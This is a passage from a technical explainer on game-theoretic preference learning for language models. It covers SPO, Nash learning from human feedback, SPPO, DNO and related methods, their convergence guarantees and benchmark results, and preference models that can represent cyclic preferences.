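$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p, p_t) \leq \mathrm{Reg}(T), \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(p, \bar p) \leq \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

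No alternative beats the average policy by more than this margin. The theorem has a factor of 2 because the error is the sum of both players' shortfalls, which are equal here.

Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, multiplies each option's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the option's reward and $\eta$ the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $n$ options, the error after $T$ rounds is at most $8\sqrt{\ln n / T}$. With three options, about 7,000 rounds bring it down to 0.1, at which point no alternative wins more than 52.5% of comparisons against the average policy. When one option clearly beats all the others, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

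The guarantee covers only the average policy. In the three-group example, the individual policies that Hedge produces never get closer to the minimax winner, as measured by KL divergence. With $r_t(y)$ for the reward of response $y$ in round $t$, one update changes the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \| p_t)$ by

$$\log \sum_y p_t(y)\, e^{\eta r_t(y)} - \eta \sum_y p^*(y)\, r_t(y).$$

The second sum is zero because every response ties with $p^*$. The first term cannot be negative because the policy's average reward against itself is zero and the exponential function is convex. The policies circle the minimax winner rather than converging to it, and only their average approaches it. Swamy et al. mention other algorithms, such as optimistic mirror descent, whose final policy also converges.

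### A reward that depends on the policy

In the notation above, SPO's policy-dependent reward is

$$r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[M(y, y')\big].$$

This is the average margin of response $y$ over the current policy's own responses. The table gives the rewards in the three-group example under three policies:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
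| One third each | 0.033 | 0.067 | −0.100 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.140 | 0.040 | −0.260 |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from a uniform policy, one step of Hedge with a learning rate of 1 gives B a probability of 35.5%, A 34.4% and C 30.1%. If developers kept using the reward from this first step, the policy would eventually produce B almost every time, which is the Borda answer. SPO instead recomputes the reward as the policy changes. When B reaches 60%, A has a larger reward than B because it beats the response that the policy now gives most often. C's reward then rises as A becomes more common.

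Repeatedly retraining an ordinary reward model can have a similar effect. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to samples from the current policy ranks responses by their average win rate against that policy, and SPO's rewards give the same ranking. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that reward-based training, including DPO, may find minimax winners on average if developers collect new comparisons from the current policy and update the reward model often enough.

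### The practical algorithm

The exact reward is an average over everything the policy might do, so SPO estimates it from samples. Swamy et al. designed the practical version for control tasks, in which an agent takes a sequence of actions, called a trajectory. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy produces a trajectory.
2. The preference function compares it with each trajectory in a queue of recent samples, typically 10 to 100 of them.
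3. The average result is the trajectory's reward. A trajectory that beats 70 of 100 others and loses to 30 gets 0.4.
4. The algorithm divides this reward equally among the steps of the trajectory, so each of 1,000 steps would get 0.0004.
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as PPO, updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

The fourth step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the shares add up to the original reward. In practice it made learning much faster, even though it doesn't identify which actions were good. The algorithm returns the policy that did best on validation data. This makes sense when one policy is clearly best. When preferences are cyclic, however, the theorem applies to the average of the policies, and any one of them may be far from the minimax winner.

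The comparisons can come from people, a language model acting as a judge, or a preference model fitted to an existing dataset. People can't respond after every sample, so developers would freeze the policy while they collect a batch of judgements.

The queue doesn't work for language models. It assumes that all trajectories attempt the same task, whereas a language model's recent outputs answer different prompts, and there is no sensible way to compare a condolence letter with a sorting program. The version for prompts therefore samples $k \geq 2$ responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

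$$r_i = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} M(y_i, y_j).$$

Suppose $k$ is 4 and each response beats all the ones after it. The rewards are then 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. The $k$ rewards always add up to zero, because each comparison adds as much to one response's reward as it takes from the other's. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, would therefore change nothing.

With $k = 2$ and a plain policy gradient, the update is

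$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, M(y_1, y_2)\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}.$$

This is P3O's update without clipping, except that it uses the margin between the two responses instead of the difference between their scores, so it can reflect cyclic preferences. This version of SPO also doesn't use the reference policy, so it has no KL penalty.

Swamy and colleagues also claim that SPO has an advantage because it learns from the policy's own outputs. In their example, a model fills the gaps in "The … orbits around the …", and the data contain one comparison, in which "Moon, Earth" is preferred to "Moon, Sun". One policy always puts "Earth" in the second gap, while another puts "Earth" after "Moon" and "Sun" after "Earth". Both give the recorded answers the same probabilities, so they have the same DPO loss. But if the model occasionally puts "Earth" in the first gap, the first policy writes that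 the Earth orbits around the Earth. A method that samples and compares complete sentences can catch this error. PPO with a reward model can too, so the advantage comes from sampling new outputs during training, not from dropping the reward model.

### Experiments with cyclic preferences

Swamy et al. tested SPO on a choice among three options and on simulated movement tasks, not on language models. A program supplied all the preferences. As a baseline, they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same kind of feedback and gave its scores to the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. They updated this reward model throughout training, once every 256 policy updates in the movement tasks. This makes the baseline stronger than standard RLHF, where developers usually train the reward model once. Performance fell consistently when they froze the reward model partway through training.

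In the three-option test, each of three populations preferred one option to another and was neutral about the other two pairs. Populations of 50%, 20% and 30% would produce the same margins as the three-group example. Swamy et al. varied these proportions and trained with PPO for 50 million steps. SPO's average choices matched the minimax winner almost exactly, whatever the proportions.

The reward-based policy typically settled on a single option. Its training used a bonus for randomness 100 times as large as SPO's, because with a smaller bonus the policy settled too early on an arbitrary option. Updating the reward model more often, which in theory should bring the method closer to SPO, made training unstable. SPO's result is an average over all of training, as the theorem requires, so it doesn't show that the final policy randomised in the right proportions.

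The second cyclic test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot from the MuJoCo physics engine, walking on a flat plane. The comparison depended on the robot's position at the end of an episode. Each position lost to those in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it around the centre, so every direction lost to another. A smaller part of the preference rewarded getting at least 10 units from the centre. Nobody could compute the minimax winner exactly, but by symmetry it should favour no direction and stay away from the centre.

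In all ten runs, the robot's final positions moved repeatedly around a circle with a radius of about 10 during training. On average, this matches the minimax winner. The robot covered the different directions by changing its policy over time, which the theory allows, so a developer who stopped training at some point might get a robot that favours one direction.

### Experiments with true rewards and noise

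The next test used tasks from DMControl, a set of simulated movement problems, and the program always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. This favoured reward models, because a reward function of the kind the baseline could learn explained every comparison. SPO still matched or improved on the reward model, using about 1 million comparisons to the baseline's 2.5 million, although neither method was tuned to save comparisons.

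The result changed when the program flipped each preference with a fixed probability. SPO then did about as well as the reward model in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the reward model learning from many comparisons across training, so that random errors partly cancel out. SPO estimates each reward only from comparisons with the current queue. If 20% of labels are wrong, a trajectory that should beat everything in the queue gets an average reward of 0.6 instead of 1. The standard error of that estimate is 0.08 with a queue of 100 and about 0.25 with a queue of 10.

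Human judgements are noisy, so this finding may matter more for language models than the success on cycles. It is less favourable than the paper's abstract, which describes SPO as robust to noisy preferences. A learned preference model could average out this noise, and Swamy and colleagues suggest testing one but did not do so. Their comparison with reward models therefore leaves out the version of SPO that developers would most likely use with human feedback.

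### Non-Markovian preferences

The last experiment concerned preferences that depend on the history of a trajectory, whereas a Markovian reward for each step depends only on the current state and action. The program preferred trajectories with a high total reward, provided that the last quarter earned no more than a fixed limit. If the limit is 50, an agent that earns at a constant rate can total at most 200, while an agent that earns 100 in each of the first three quarters and then slows to 50 can total 350.

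SPO consistently exceeded four times the limit, the most a policy can earn at a constant pace, while the reward-based policy often failed to. Its reward model was Markovian, so it had to assign the same reward to an action in a given state both early in the episode, when the program favoured earning more, and near the end, when the program might not.

This is a weakness of scoring each step separately. A single score for the whole trajectory can express the preference exactly if it equals the total reward when the last quarter stays within the limit and a very low number when it doesn't. These preferences contain no cycle. The experiment therefore provides no evidence against a reward model that scores the entire trajectory.

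Reward models for language models usually take earlier text into account. Halpern and colleagues define a reward model as a function of the complete prompt and response, and the prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation. Such a model can penalise an essay whose conclusion contradicts its opening, or an answer that repeats itself, although neither fault lies in any single word. Even a reward for each token can depend on earlier text, because the state in text generation normally includes everything written so far. The objection still applies when the reward model sees only a fragment, for example if developers score each turn of a long conversation without showing the model the earlier ones. Giving the model the full conversation would also solve that problem.

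## Nash learning from human feedback for language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) sets up a game similar to SPO's for language models. Developers first train a preference model on human comparisons, then train a policy towards the equilibrium of the game, whose payoffs come from that model. Without further changes, this equilibrium would be the minimax winner.

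### The preference model and the regularised game

To build the preference model, Munos and colleagues gave a language model a Reddit post and two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They converted one of the model's output values into a probability with the logistic function, then trained the model on 92,820 human comparisons. A preference model with three billion parameters reached a peak accuracy of about 78% on test data, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. One with 11 billion parameters did only slightly better.

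A preference model also depends less than a reward model on which pairs the annotators compared. In the three-group example, comparing A with B twice as often moves A ahead of B in the reward model's fitted scores. A preference model with enough data still predicts 65%, 75% and 60%, because it can fit each pair separately. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can therefore keep their preference model and add to it as the policy changes, whereas they would have to retrain a reward model completely. With limited data, though, a preference model is more accurate on the kinds of response it has seen than on other kinds.

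That is one reason to keep the policy near the reference policy. Munos and colleagues charge each player for its own divergence, with a coefficient $\tau$:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalties, the game can have many. For example, if raters split evenly on every pair, every policy is an equilibrium of the game without penalties, but only the reference policy is an equilibrium of the regularised game.

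The equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$ satisfies

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)/\tau}.$$

This resembles the formula for the best policy in standard RLHF, with a response's win rate against the policy itself in place of a fixed score. In the three-group example with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium depends on $\tau$ as follows:

| $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
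| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| 0 (minimax winner) | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The penalty therefore changes the solution. When $\tau$ is 0.1, a policy that always gives A beats the equilibrium policy 52.5% of the time. In general, an opponent's win rate can exceed one half by at most $\tau$ times the amount by which its divergence from the reference policy exceeds the equilibrium policy's. Lowering $\tau$ tightens this limit, but it also lets the policy move towards responses on which the preference model is less reliable.

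### Nash-MD and convergence of the final policy

SPO's guarantee covers the average of all the policies produced during training. To sample from that average, developers would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the versions' weights into a single model takes less storage but does not generally give the same distribution of responses.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method), avoids this because its final policy converges. Each update has two steps. The first mixes the current policy with the reference policy, using a step size $\eta$:

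$$\pi^{\mathrm{mix}}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

The second raises the probability of responses that do well against this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{mix}}_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi^{\mathrm{mix}}_t)}.$$

Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$. The mixture gives them about 21%, 57% and 21%. Against the mixture, A wins 56% of the time, B 52% and C 38%, so the new policy gives them 23%, 58% and 19%.

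The main theorem bounds the distance from the equilibrium after each update:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \leq (1 - \eta\tau)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

The pull towards the reference policy shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\tau$, while the $2\eta^2$ term accounts for the error from a finite step size. With $\tau = 0$ the distance does not shrink, which fits the earlier result that unregularised policies circle the minimax winner. With decreasing step sizes, the distance after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For $\tau = 0.1$, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates.

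Plain self-play uses the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture. Its final policy also converges in the regularised game, but Munos and colleagues note that the known rate depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any possible response. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of $10^{-100}$. The bound for Nash-MD does not depend on the smallest response probability.

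The exact update requires a win rate for every possible response, so the version for neural networks uses a policy gradient. The policy generates $y$, the opponent generates $y'$, and the update is

$$\nabla \log \pi(y) \left( P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right).$$

The opponent is again a mixture, computed one token at a time, but the reference policy's weight in it is now a separate setting. A weight of 0 gives self-play, and a weight of 1 gives a fixed opponent, as in IPO.

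The theorem does not cover this version. Munos and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with $\tau = 0.008$. Even if each step were an exact update, the theorem would guarantee only a distance of at most about 12.5, which is too large to be informative.

### Nash-MD's results on summarisation

Munos and colleagues fine-tuned a T5X-L model on TL;DR summaries and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to judge the results. The table gives each policy's win rate against the supervised starting model and against a policy trained by RLHF. Each figure comes from 2,000 samples and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

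| Policy | Against the supervised model | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Mixture, weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fixed opponent (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

All five policies used the same preference model, penalty and number of steps, and all generated new responses throughout training. The differences between them must therefore come from the choice of opponent, not from fresh samples. Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy with a fixed opponent overfitted to beating that opponent. Its training signal would also have weakened as it began to win nearly every comparison.

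The comparison with RLHF is less controlled. The RLHF policy also learned from fresh samples for 10,000 steps, but with a different learned model and KL penalty. Self-play did no better than RLHF, and the best mixture was one of several that Munos and colleagues tried. They say they did not intend the experiment to show that either approach is superior.

Under the preference model it had trained on, with the KL penalties included, self-play scored 74% against RLHF. The drop to 49% may come partly from leaving out the penalties and partly from the policy having learned quirks of the preference model that PaLM 2 did not have.

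Munos and colleagues also trained against an opponent whose weights were a running average of the policy's past weights. The averaged policy beat the final policy 66% of the time in one run and 48% in another, so the experiment gives no general reason to prefer either policy.

### SPPO's regression on win rates

Yue Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, wanted an algorithm that was easier to run on language models than PPO. SPPO starts from the same update as Hedge, without a penalty for leaving the original reference policy:

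$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}}{Z_t(x)}.$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the current policy, and $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

Developers can estimate the win rate from samples, but $Z_t(x)$ is as hard to compute as the constant in DPO's derivation. SPPO replaces $\log Z_t(x)$ with $\eta/2$, whereas DPO cancels its constant by comparing two responses. SPPO's replacement becomes exact as the number of samples grows if one response in each pair is certain to win and either is equally likely to be the winner, because each response's win rate then approaches one half. In the three-group example, with a uniform policy and $\eta = 1$, the true value of $\log Z_t(x)$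 is 0.5006, compared with SPPO's 0.5.

The new policy then minimises the squared error

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta \Big( \hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \Big) \right)^{2},$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. With $\eta = 1$, one that wins 70% should become $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, times as likely.

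In the experiments, one iteration had these steps:

1. The current policy generated five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the responses to each prompt with one another.
3. Each response's estimated win rate was its average probability of winning against all five, counting itself as a tie. A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 against the others got $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7$.
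4. The developers kept the responses that PairRM scored highest and lowest.
5. They fitted the new policy to the win rates of those two responses, and it became the current policy for the next iteration.

SPPO sets a target for each response's probability, whereas DPO and IPO control only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. In the earlier example, both responses started at 0.2, and IPO's loss allowed them to fall to 0.033 and 0.020. With SPPO's loss for a single labelled pair, the targets are about 0.33 and 0.12 if the first response always wins and $\eta = 1$.

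The experiments used $\eta = 1{,}000$, so a response with a 70% win rate would have to become $e^{200}$ times as likely. Training almost certainly stops far short of that, and the loss mainly serves to move the policy in the right direction. At the start of an iteration, its gradient is proportional to an ordinary policy gradient with $\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}$ as the reward. Yue Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy-gradient method because it collects samples once per iteration instead of at every step.

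SPPO's guarantee applies to the average policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and assumes that each regression reaches its optimum. But the experiments ran for three iterations and used the final policy. With two responses and three rounds, the earlier bound for Hedge, $8\sqrt{\ln n/T}$, is 3.8, which is uninformative because no margin can exceed 1. The theorem motivates the loss function but doesn't show that the resulting model was near an equilibrium.

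### Direct Nash optimization, online IPO and INPO

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DNO, which starts from the same update as SPPO but trains on pairs of responses. It fits the difference between two responses' implicit rewards to the difference between their win rates, so $Z_t(x)$ cancels exactly. Its loss is a cross-entropy with the target $\sigma(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2))$, where $r_t$ is the win rate against the current policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this target never exceeds $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73.

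The practical version is much closer to DPO. A strong language model rates the policy's responses together with one written by a teacher model. Developers keep only pairs with a large gap in ratings, treat the target as 1, and train with the DPO loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented this version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They describe it as an iterative, on-policy form of DPO and note that it does not inherit the theoretical guarantees. The ratings put all the responses to a prompt in a single order, so the practical version cannot learn from the cyclic preferences that motivated the theory.

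Online IPO keeps the IPO loss but generates both responses from the current policy at each step. This changes the opponent from a fixed distribution to the policy itself. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the IPO loss. For a fresh pair, the loss is $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, and a step that reduces it moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\left( \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta h \right) \nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}.$$

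With $\beta = 0$, this is SPO's update for two samples when a single label decides the winner. The $\beta h$ term adds the KL penalty. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) points out this equivalence with a self-play policy gradient whose baseline comes from the other sample, as in RLOO. Offline and online IPO therefore use the same loss but solve different problems.

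Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) also uses the regularised game. It minimises a squared loss on labelled pairs of responses from the current policy, which avoids the comparisons needed to estimate each response's win rate.

### Stabilising self-play with a second anchor

Most convergence proofs let the algorithm set the probability of each response directly, but a neural network can change those probabilities only through shared parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that, in this more realistic setting, the final policy from self-play policy gradients converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, training may become unstable because every update also changes the opponent.

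The effect appears in the three-group example even though the algorithm can set each probability directly. In the mirror-descent form of self-play, which is Nash-MD with the current policy as the opponent, small deviations from the equilibrium shrink to zero with a step size of 1 and $\tau = 0.01$. But with the same step size and $\tau = 0.001$, they grow by about 0.3% per step, and the policy spirals away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps would prevent this but slow down training.

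Tiapkin and colleagues address this with a proximal-point method, which adds a second KL penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, the anchor. The algorithm approximately solves this more strongly regularised game, makes the solution the new anchor, and repeats. As the policy and its anchor converge, the second penalty falls to zero, so unlike a larger $\tau$ it doesn't move the final equilibrium. In the example with $\tau = 0.001$, a second penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 makes self-play with a step size of 1 stable again. Near the equilibrium, each new anchor is then about a tenth as far from it as the last.

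The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of past weights as the second anchor. Tiapkin and colleagues report that it was competitive with other methods on synthetic games and in training language models. Their proofs require conditions that hold for simple policies but nobody can guarantee for a large language model. The bound for noisy gradients also requires batches that grow during training.

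### Where the benchmark gains come from

Game-based methods usually generate new responses in several rounds, while standard DPO trains once on a fixed dataset. A gain over standard DPO could therefore come from the fresh samples rather than the game-based objective. Yue Wu and colleagues' experiments help separate these effects because they also ran DPO and IPO iteratively, with the same prompts and preference model as their own method. All three methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had a length-controlled win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent.

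| Method | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

In the first iteration, DPO and IPO each gained 6.7 points and SPPO gained 7.7, so most of SPPO's initial gain did not depend on its loss. After that, SPPO kept improving while the other two declined. The number of iterations and fresh sampling alone cannot explain the later gap.

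However, the DPO baseline may have been weak. The company Snorkel had already trained a model from the same starting point with three rounds of DPO and PairRM, and it scored 26.4%, 2.1 points below SPPO. The standard error of a win rate near 28% on 805 prompts is about 1.6 points if each comparison counts as an independent win or loss. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, SPPO scored 7.59 and Snorkel's model scored 7.58. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, SPPO led by 23.3 to 20.7.

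A better loss also doesn't show that the game formulation helps. In theory, iterative IPO approaches the equilibrium too, yet it had the lowest score. PairRM supplied the payoffs during training, and when it was also the judge, IPO's final policy beat SPPO's. The policy that did better at the game therefore did worse on the benchmark. Yue Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers. IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters, while SPPO's averaged 2,163.

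In another test, SPPO estimated win rates against the whole policy from only the chosen and rejected responses instead of all five. These win rates connect SPPO to the game, but estimating them from fewer samples lowered the final length-controlled win rate only slightly, from 28.5% to 28.3%. The win rate without length control fell more, from 31.0% to 28.2%, and answers became shorter.

SPPO also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%, but Yue Wu and colleagues did not report iterative DPO or IPO results for that model. Tsai and colleagues cite a published score of 44.7% for the same starting model trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that assumes an underlying score. They also cite 42.6% for INPO, which started from a different Llama-3-8B model. These results come from separate projects, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a model can score high on this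 benchmark without being trained through a game.

Rosset and colleagues used DNO to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. Much of this gain may come from the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote some of the responses used in training and also rated the responses.

Tsai and colleagues tested the practical version on other models, with GPT-4o as teacher, judge and opponent. Three iterations raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 6.8% to 18.4%. In a separate set of runs, they changed one component at a time:

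- Removing the teacher's responses, removing pairs replayed from earlier iterations, or keeping only pairs in which the teacher's response won lowered the score by 6 to 10 points.
- Varying the number of fresh samples per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1 points.
- Varying the required gap in ratings changed it by at most 2.4 points.

The components that mattered most are not part of the game. Every setting included at least one fresh sample, so the small effect of the number of samples doesn't show that fresh samples are unimportant. Tsai and colleagues cite other work that found on-policy sampling was the main advantage of online over offline training.

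Tsai and colleagues report only single runs, and judges tend to favour models trained on the judges' own outputs. With open-weight models as annotators, the runs kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. The researchers did not test how much simply fine-tuning on the teacher's responses would have achieved.

### The maximal-lottery experiment

General benchmarks do not show whether a policy handles cyclic preferences correctly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests this with the pretrained model Gemma 2 2B and a single prompt asking for the model's favourite colour. Three equal groups of simulated voters ranked red, green and blue so that their pooled preferences formed a symmetrical cycle. One copy of the model was trained with SPO, and another with PPO on a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to 2,048 comparisons.

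The SPO policy gave each colour about 33% of the time, and this even split is the minimax winner. The RLHF policy settled on one colour, green in the reported run.

The two training procedures differed in ways that favoured this result. The SPO policy trained for 30 epochs and the RLHF policy for four. Only the SPO policy had a bonus for randomness, and 10% of each of its batches consisted of colours drawn uniformly. Both push a policy towards choosing each colour equally often, which was the correct answer in this test. SPO also looked up the voters' preferences in the dataset, while RLHF had to learn a reward model.

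A second test makes it unlikely that the additions alone produced the result. In the earlier example of five voters, SPO almost always chose blue, the majority's favourite, and RLHF chose red, the Borda winner. When the experimenters removed green, SPO still chose blue, while RLHF switched to blue. SPO's policy therefore did not always become uniform. An uneven cycle, such as the one whose minimax winner has probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, would have been a harder test, because a bonus for randomness would have pushed the policy away from the correct answer.

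## Preference models that can represent cycles

SPO, Nash learning and SPPO all need comparisons between new responses throughout training. People can't judge pairs that quickly, so the comparisons usually come from a model trained on earlier judgements or from a language model acting as a judge. Comparisons from a scalar reward model would never form a cycle, so these methods can handle cyclic preferences only if the preference model can represent them.

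Two kinds of preference model can represent cycles. A pairwise model takes both responses as input together and outputs the probability that one is preferred to the other. An embedding model converts each response separately into a short list of numbers, then compares the lists.

### Models that read both responses

A pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses as one input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that developers build these models in different ways. PairRM joins the three texts with separator markers and adds a classification layer at the last token. Munos and colleagues' model uses one of the language model's existing outputs, so it needs no extra layer. Developers can also prompt an existing language model to act as a judge, without training it for the task. In each case the model compares the two responses directly instead of scoring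 each one separately, so it can represent a cycle.

Reading both responses together should also help a model check one answer against the other, but the evidence for this is weak. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He et al., 2026) compared a pairwise model called GRAM with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. GRAM sometimes did better on helpfulness and harmlessness, but consistently worse on following instructions and mathematics.

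They also trained pairwise judges to write out their reasoning before naming the better response. The judges trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched the labels 64.7% of the time on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instructions and 53.7% on mathematics, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method, which generates reasoning about each response separately and fits the scores with a Bradley-Terry likelihood, reached 70.4%, 61.4% and 85.4%. Formatting errors may have lowered the pairwise results, but a published judge with additional supervised training did no better on instructions and only slightly better on mathematics. These tests measure agreement with one label per pair, so they don't show which design handles cycles better.

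### Sensitivity to order

Swapping two responses should turn a 70% probability that the first is better into 30%, but a pairwise model doesn't guarantee this. A language model processes text from left to right, so how it processes the second response can depend on the first, but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric.

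*BayesJudge* (2026) used SummEval, a dataset of summaries, to count how often judges gave conflicting verdicts when the order of two responses changed. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had 908 such cases and chose whichever response came second in 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329 cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 142. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite bias in GPT-4o-mini, with the first response winning on 21 of 29 questions. Correcting for a judge's bias on one task may therefore increase its bias on another.

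The effect can also be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at a time, and a response's chance of being ranked first varied only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. That is a concern for self-play, where both responses come from the same policy.

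Order effects can create cycles even when nobody's preferences are cyclic. Suppose three responses are equally good and a judge always picks the one it sees first. If it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, A gets 60% and B gets 40%. Averaging restores the symmetry but doesn't recover the lost information. For example, a judge that always picks the second response gives every pair an average of 50%. Another remedy adds a term for display order to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimates it from the data, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) develops for combining several judges. Developers can also reward a judge during training for giving the same verdict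 in both orders.

Scoring responses one at a time with a prompted judge doesn't remove order effects entirely. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges follow a rubric, the order of the rubric's items affects the scores. Even for the least biased judge, correcting for order changed the top-ranked response 21% to 38% of the time.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model (GPM) to represent cycles without reading responses in pairs. (Feng and colleagues use the same abbreviation for "generative preference model", which is something else.) GPM gives each response a vector, called its embedding. In the simplest version, the vector for response $y_i$ has two coordinates, $(a_i, b_i)$, and the comparison is

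$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(y_i \succ y_j) = \sigma\big(s(y_i \succ y_j)\big).$$

Swapping the responses changes only the sign of $s$, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A response compared with itself gets a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. The model processes each response separately, so the order effects described above cannot occur.

If the vectors have length 1, $s$ is the sine of the angle from $y_i$ to $y_j$, measured anticlockwise. Each response therefore beats those less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Place A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240:

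$$A = (1,\, 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\, -0.87).$$

B is 120 degrees ahead of A, C is 120 degrees ahead of B, and A is 120 degrees ahead of C. Each pair has a score of 0.87, so each response beats the next with 70% probability. Multiplying the scores by 3 would raise this to 93%.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each response's first coordinate is its reward and its second is 1, so the formula becomes $r_i - r_j$. Vectors of different lengths can reproduce the three-group example. With $(1, 0)$ for A, $(0, 0.62)$ for B and $(-1.77, -0.41)$ for C, the model gives 65% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 60% for C over A.

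Larger versions use $k$ two-dimensional subspaces, each with its own pair of coordinates and its own weight, and add up the weighted scores:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \lambda_1 \big(a_{i,1} b_{j,1} - b_{i,1} a_{j,1}\big) + \cdots + \lambda_k \big(a_{i,k} b_{j,k} - b_{i,k} a_{j,k}\big).$$

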